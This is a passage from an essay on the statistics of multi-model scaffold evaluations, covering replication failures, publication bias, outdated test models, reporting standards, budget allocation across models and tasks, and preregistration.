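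The clearest finding is that Rudyk and colleagues did not reproduce the original study's results with the same model. On the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o solved 47.7% without any technique in Khojah and colleagues' data and 42.3% in the new runs. The gain from worked examples fell from 3.9 points to a little over 1. A change of model generation can't explain this because both studies used GPT-4o, although a provider can update a model without changing its name. The cause could also lie in the setup, since Rudyk and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens and reached the model through an intermediary service.

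The gains from larger scaffolds don't seem to have faded in the same way. In GAIA experiments with models from 2026, Starace still found large differences between scaffolds and concluded that these differences won't necessarily shrink as models improve. However, he ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model plan first may help less when the model's own reasoning is on.

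### Results that nobody published

Positive results are published more often than null ones, and this publication bias can bring gains that aren't real into the literature. Sometimes a journal rejects the null result, but often the researchers never write it up. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that a related pressure influenced EmotionPrompt's choice of the best of 11 sentences.

Suppose a scaffold truly adds 2 points, and many teams test it, each with a standard error of 4 points. If teams publish only when they find a significant gain, about 7% of all the teams will publish, and their gains will average 9.6 points. A fixed-effect meta-analysis of 20 such papers would give a confidence interval of about 7.9 to 11.4 points. Adding more papers would narrow the interval around this inflated average, much as testing more models against an unfair baseline narrows the interval around a biased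 estimate.

The published gains would also agree closely, because the filter removes everything below 7.8 points. Cochran's *Q* would be about 3, compared with about 19 expected from sampling error alone, and the estimated between-model standard deviation would be zero. Results that agree more closely than their standard errors imply are therefore a warning sign of such filtering.

The usual check for unpublished studies is a funnel plot. Each study is a point, with its gain on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. If no studies are missing, the points form an upside-down funnel, because small studies scatter widely around the average and large ones lie close to it. If small studies with poor results went unpublished, the lower left corner of the funnel is empty. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by regressing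 the results on their precision.

Funnel plots work badly for scaffold research:

- A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten studies, and few scaffolds have that many independent tests. Ten models in one paper don't count as ten studies, because the decision to publish applied to all of them together.
- Papers that use the same benchmark have similar standard errors, so their points lie at nearly the same height and form no funnel.
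- The plot can be lopsided when no study is missing. On a benchmark that models almost solve, gains are small and so are their standard errors. Easy benchmarks then fill the top of the plot with small gains, while harder ones put larger gains lower down.

Studies that test different things are hard to compare, even when none is biased. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (2025) surveyed methods that send a model a series of prompts and combine the answers. It found that the benchmarks and models used varied widely, so differences between published gains may reflect only what each team tested.

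Sprague and colleagues combined new experiments with a meta-analysis of published results. They searched all 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared reasoning with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from reasoning was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

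"To CoT or not to CoT?" did not correct its averages of published gains for publication bias, which could have skewed them in either direction. A team promoting a new form of step-by-step prompting has a reason to report large gains, but a team using it as a baseline may put little effort into it. The paper's new runs on 14 models are better evidence because they include every result, and they also show gains concentrated in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Without such runs, the average in a meta-analysis of published scaffold gains is probably an overestimate.

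### Papers that test old models

Even unbiased studies can describe models that few people still use. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used an automated pipeline to find 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models on applied work such as medicine, law, coding or education. For each paper, they compared the strongest model it tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150.

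Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This 10.45-point gap grew by about 4 points a year. Starace cites an earlier version of the audit, which covered 4,766 papers and gave a median of 10.85. In the current version, 4,766 is the number of papers with full text available.

The estimated size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests were run, which most papers don't state. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay would give a median gap of 14.8 points, and assuming a year's delay would give 3.8. For the 746 papers that state a date and could be scored, the median was 3.5 points. Those papers may have been done more carefully than most, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between these figures. It was above zero in every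 version of the analysis.

The audit excludes papers that develop a prompting technique without testing it on applied work, so its evidence about scaffold research is indirect. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any experiments, and they caution that a result isn't wrong just because the tested model was behind the frontier. Among 524 full-text papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% stated whether it was on. Without that information, a replicator can't tell whether the original baseline already included step-by-step reasoning.

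### Telling the explanations apart

Two experiments can usually show which of the three reasons explains a missing gain. One repeats the original test with the same models, prompts and tasks, and with enough runs and tasks to detect the published gain. The other runs an equally precise test on newer models.

| Reason the gain vanished | Precise test on the original models | Precise test on newer models |
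|---|---|---|
| It was never real | No gain | No gain |
| It was real for older models | Gain | No gain |
| The first replication was too weak | Gain | Gain |

This assumes that the tasks suit the technique and leave room to improve. If a gain on the original tasks disappears on new tasks with the same models, the effect may be limited to certain questions, like the one Meincke and colleagues found.

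Step-by-step prompting belongs in the middle row. Repeating the question may belong in the last row, because its original gain was smaller than the replication could reliably detect in one model. Adding emotional sentences to human-written prompts produced only a tiny average gain in the original study, so there was little to replicate.

Researchers can no longer repeat a test on the original model once a company withdraws it or changes it without notice. Models with public weights avoid this problem because anyone who has kept the same files can still run them. Vaugrante and colleagues added two such models in 2025, Vicuna and BLOOM, both of which were in the original EmotionPrompt study.

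## What a multi-model report should contain

A replicator who still has the original model also needs the original baseline prompt, the settings and the rule for counting failed runs. Published results usually leave some of this out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

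### The parts of a report

The table lists what a multi-model report should state, in the order a reader needs it.

| What the team states | The error a reader can then catch |
|---|---|
| The question, and which reading of "helps" the results should support | An average gain presented as a gain for every model |
| How the team chose the models and tasks, and whether it had seen results by then | Models or tasks picked because they did well |
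| Every model's baseline, score with the scaffold, gain and interval | A large percentage that comes from a tiny baseline |
| The mean gain, tau and the prediction interval | An average that hides large differences between models |
| Models and groups of tasks that got worse | A harmful effect behind "most models improve" |
| Tokens, money and time in both conditions | A gain that extra attempts at the baseline would match |
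| Failed and excluded runs, with the gain calculated both ways | A fault that affected one condition more than the other |
| The score of every run on every task | Mistakes in any of the other parts |

A report should explain its choice of tasks in some detail, because the gain can depend on the field. In SkillsBench, skills raised scores by 28.8 points on the 14 natural science tasks and by 11.6 points on the 16 software engineering tasks. A programmer who reads only the overall mean gain of 16.6 points may expect too much, although some of the difference between fields could be due to chance because each has so few tasks.

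Readers also need to know what the team tried and dropped. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators who adjust their method between runs record what they changed, why, and how the results differed. Readers can then count the versions and judge how much the best version's score probably overstates its true performance.

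The rule for handling failed runs can change the measured gain from a scaffold. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues counted a timeout as a failure only when they had no completed run to replace it. This can hide timeouts that the scaffold causes. Suppose a model solves half of the runs that finish, with or without skills, but 20% of runs time out with skills and 5% without. A user would see a success rate of 40% with skills and 47.5% without, a loss of 7.5 points, while a table of completed runs would show 50% in both conditions. Li and colleagues state their rule, which lets readers spot the problem. A count of replaced timeouts in each condition would show whether it matters.

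A report should also state how often each model used the scaffold. Without this figure, a gain near zero could mean either that the instructions were useless or that the agent never opened them. Li and colleagues measured how often agents opened the skills supplied for a task, and found that many failures came after an agent had read them.

The summary should give the exact formula of the statistical model. Mandujano Reyes first analysed his six models with a term for each question's subject but none for the question itself, and got a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding a term for the question lowered the standard error to 1.30, because the analysis could then take into account that all the models had answered the same questions.

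A report can publish every score without publishing the tasks. Readers can recalculate every interval from a file that lists scores by task number. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends holding back part of a test set, since developers may train later models on anything public.

### One table, two abstracts

A careless abstract could summarise SkillsBench like this:

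> Skills make language models up to 93% better, with improvements on all 18 models tested.

The 93% is one model's relative gain from a low baseline, the 18 "models" are really 15, and "improvements on all" includes gains that chance could explain. An accurate version needs more words:

> Curated skills raised the mean success rate of 18 configurations (15 models) on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points (95% interval 13 to 20). A comparable new model would probably gain between 6 and 27 points on these tasks.

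The intervals in this sentence are based on the rough standard errors used so far. A team with its own run-by-run results should calculate the intervals from the paired differences.

A forest plot shows the same results model by model. This one has five of the 18 rows, all in OpenHands, and a summary of all 18 at the bottom. The horizontal axis shows the gain in percentage points.

```
GLM 5.1                     |                ---------o--------  +25.7 (17.4 to 34.0)
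MiniMax M2.7                |        --------o-------            +16.8 (9.4 to 24.2)
GPT-5.5                     |      ---------o--------            +15.8 (7.5 to 24.1)
Claude Opus 4.8             |-------o---------                   +8.4 (-0.1 to 16.9)
Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite    ---|---o-------                         +4.1 (-2.5 to 10.7)

Mean of all 18 rows         |            <---#-->                +16.5 (13.4 to 19.7)
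Next comparable model       |     ======================         (5.6 to 27.4)

                       -5   0         10        20        30
```

Each circle marks a measured gain, and the dashes show its 95% interval. The vertical line marks zero gain. An interval that touches or crosses this line, like those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is compatible with no gain. The mean comes from the random-effects calculation, so it differs slightly from the plain average of 16.6. The bar below the mean is the prediction interval. Printed forest plots usually draw the mean as a diamond and use larger markers for rows with more weight.

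Readers of the plot may mistakenly count the rows that cross zero, which is vote counting, or treat two overlapping intervals as proof that two models gain equally. The plot also can't reveal a weak baseline, which would move every row to the right.

A team that ranks the models should also report the uncertainty of the ranks. Xu and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish an interval for each entry's rank alongside a score corrected for selection. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders each had an 80% interval from first to sixth place.

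### If the abstract has room for one number

If an abstract has room for only one figure, it should be the mean gain in percentage points, which is 16.6 for SkillsBench. Selection inflates the largest gain, and a relative gain means little without its baseline. If there is room for more, the best addition is the mean scores without and with the scaffold (33.9% and 50.5%), from which readers can calculate the gain on any scale. If the title or abstract recommends the scaffold for new models, the prediction interval should come next.

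### Spending a fixed budget

Cost is a more serious objection. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the 21,730 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or roughly $1.84 a run. Most of the report adds no cost, because intervals, tau, losses and failure counts can all be computed from runs the team has already paid for. The expensive decision is how to divide the runs among models, tasks and repeats.

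Suppose a team tests *M* models on *N* tasks, with *T* runs per task in each condition, for a total of 2*MNT* runs. If the models and tasks are random samples of their kinds, the variance of the mean gain is

τ²/*M* + γ²/*N* + (δ² + 2σ²/*T*) / (*MN*)

τ is the between-model standard deviation. γ measures how much the gain varies across tasks in a way that all models share, and δ measures how much it varies for particular model-task pairs. σ is the standard deviation of a single run.

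The next table assumes that τ is 5 points, γ and δ are both 20, and σ is 33.5. These values fit the SkillsBench results and the run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Every design uses 2,610 runs, which would cost about $4,800 at the leaderboard's average price. The last column assumes that the team estimates τ correctly.

| Models | Tasks | Runs per condition | Standard error of the mean gain | Standard error of one model's gain | Prediction interval |
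|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | ±27.6 |
| 5 | 87 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.2 | ±16.9 |
| 5 | 261 | 1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | ±16.1 |
| 9 | 145 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.6 | ±13.2 |
| 15 | 87 | 1 | 2.9 | 5.9 | ±12.4 |

The best design depends on the claim. Nine models on 145 tasks give the most precise estimate of the mean gain, while 15 models on 87 tasks give the narrowest forecast of a new model's gain. Five models on 261 tasks are the better choice for showing that every tested model gains.

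If every run costs the same, using runs on another model always improves the estimate of the mean gain more than using them on repeats. The run noise term in the formula, 2σ²/(*MNT*), depends only on the total number of runs, so moving runs from repeats to new models leaves it unchanged and shrinks two of the other terms. New tasks are better than repeats for the same reason.

Repeating runs is worthwhile when setting up a new model takes a lot of resources, or when no more suitable models or tasks exist. Under the same assumptions, three runs per condition on 87 tasks are the best choice only if setting up a model takes as many resources as about 1,800 runs, on top of the 522 runs for that model. A team that runs everything once should still repeat some tasks, because otherwise it can't separate run noise from real differences between tasks.

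Whether to add models or tasks depends on the first two terms of the formula. They are equal when there are γ²/τ² tasks for each model, which is 16 under these assumptions. SkillsBench has fewer than five tasks per configuration, so adding tasks would improve its estimate of the mean gain more than adding models would.

A team can also decide how many repeats to run as results come in. The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* notes that some evaluations now take hundreds of millions of tokens. It describes a tool that applies the early-stopping method Pilditch tested and logs the reason for every stop. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, also recommend sequential tests, which account for repeated looks at the data. Checking an ordinary *p*-value after every batch and stopping at the first significant gain would produce far more than 5% false positives.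 The report should therefore state the stopping rule and the number of runs in each cell.

### What official guidance covers

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, is a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, open for comment until March 2026. It calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends that evaluators define the accuracy they are estimating and disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. It also uses data from 22 models to show how a mixed-effects analysis separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question.

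The UK guidance applies more directly to scaffold studies. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers attempts to get the best performance from a model with prompts, tools and agent scaffolds. Its checklist includes an appropriate baseline, a specific type of analysis, a pilot study and protection against data leakage. Researchers at the institute also report negative results to one another, which prevents duplicated work but doesn't make those results public.

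ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. ISED suggests that if a second model scores 87, the overlapping intervals may leave no statistical reason to prefer it, but a report should use a paired test for such comparisons.

AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several principles on which the ten members of the network behind the NAAIMES guidance agree, including objectives set in advance, uncertainty estimates, and headline findings that non-specialists can understand. The members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. NAAIMES also recommends power analysis and a number of items and trials that balances precision against budget, but it does not cover the interpretation of results or the special problems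 of agents. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

Most of this advice concerns the score of one system. A team could follow it and still highlight the largest of 18 gains and its confidence interval.

### What medicine and machine learning require

Medical reporting rules fit better, because a multi-model study resembles both a trial and a meta-analysis. CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, requires the result in each group and the size of the effect with its precision, such as a confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes it asks for both the absolute and the relative effect, which for SkillsBench would be 16.6 points and 49%. A flow diagram shows how many participants each group lost and why. The equivalent in a scaffold study is a count of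 runs started, failed, excluded and analysed in each condition. The version of CONSORT for abstracts also requires the effect and its precision.

PRISMA, the standard for systematic reviews, requires an effect estimate and its precision for every study, ideally in a table or plot. It also requires a summary with a measure of heterogeneity. Its accompanying guidance lists tau squared, *I*² and the prediction interval as examples of such measures, so a review can comply without reporting a prediction interval.

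Machine learning has lighter reporting rules. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has authors complete a checklist that covers error bars and computing resources. One item is about whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for example on failed or preliminary runs. Authors may answer "no" to any question if they give a reason. The checklist has no item on differences between models.

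### Preregistration

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol in which evaluators preregister right after the planning stage and can make later changes if they document and justify them. The paper points out that outsiders can't detect selective reporting from the finished report alone.

The plan for a scaffold study should fix the scaffold version, the baseline, the scale, the rule for failed runs and the choice of models. Instead of listing the models, a team can register a rule for choosing them, such as taking the newest model from each of eight companies on a given date.

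Registration is easier to evade here than in medicine. A clinical trial can take years, but a team can run a benchmark in a few days and register its "plan" afterwards. Registering a finished scaffold and then testing it on the next several models released would prevent this, because the team can't have run those models beforehand. It would also test the claim that the scaffold helps new models.

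*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences require authors to state whether they preregistered, and that reviewers check how many configurations a team tested. Unregistered results would count as exploratory. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting exact *p*-values with effect sizes and intervals, and using a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact. By the rough formula, 13 of the 18 SkillsBench gains pass that threshold, compared with 15 at 0.05.

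### Whether rules change practice

The medical evidence is encouraging but mostly observational. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations of more than 16,000 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, 45% of trials in endorsing journals adequately described how the researchers concealed group assignments, compared with 22% elsewhere. Careful journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, so the rules may not have caused the whole difference.

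Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration was required. Registration may have caused this fall by preventing selective reporting, but other research practices changed in the same period.

Enforcing reporting standards also matters. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. Fifty-eight trials had discrepancies that called for a correction letter, although all five journals endorsed CONSORT.

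The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with public code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, when the conference introduced both a reproducibility checklist and a policy on sharing code, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Their system instead extracts the information from existing records, but the median benchmark still had only 10.7% of the documentation it looks for. Requiring a file with one row per run may work better than a longer form, because a program can check at submission that no model, task or condition is missing.
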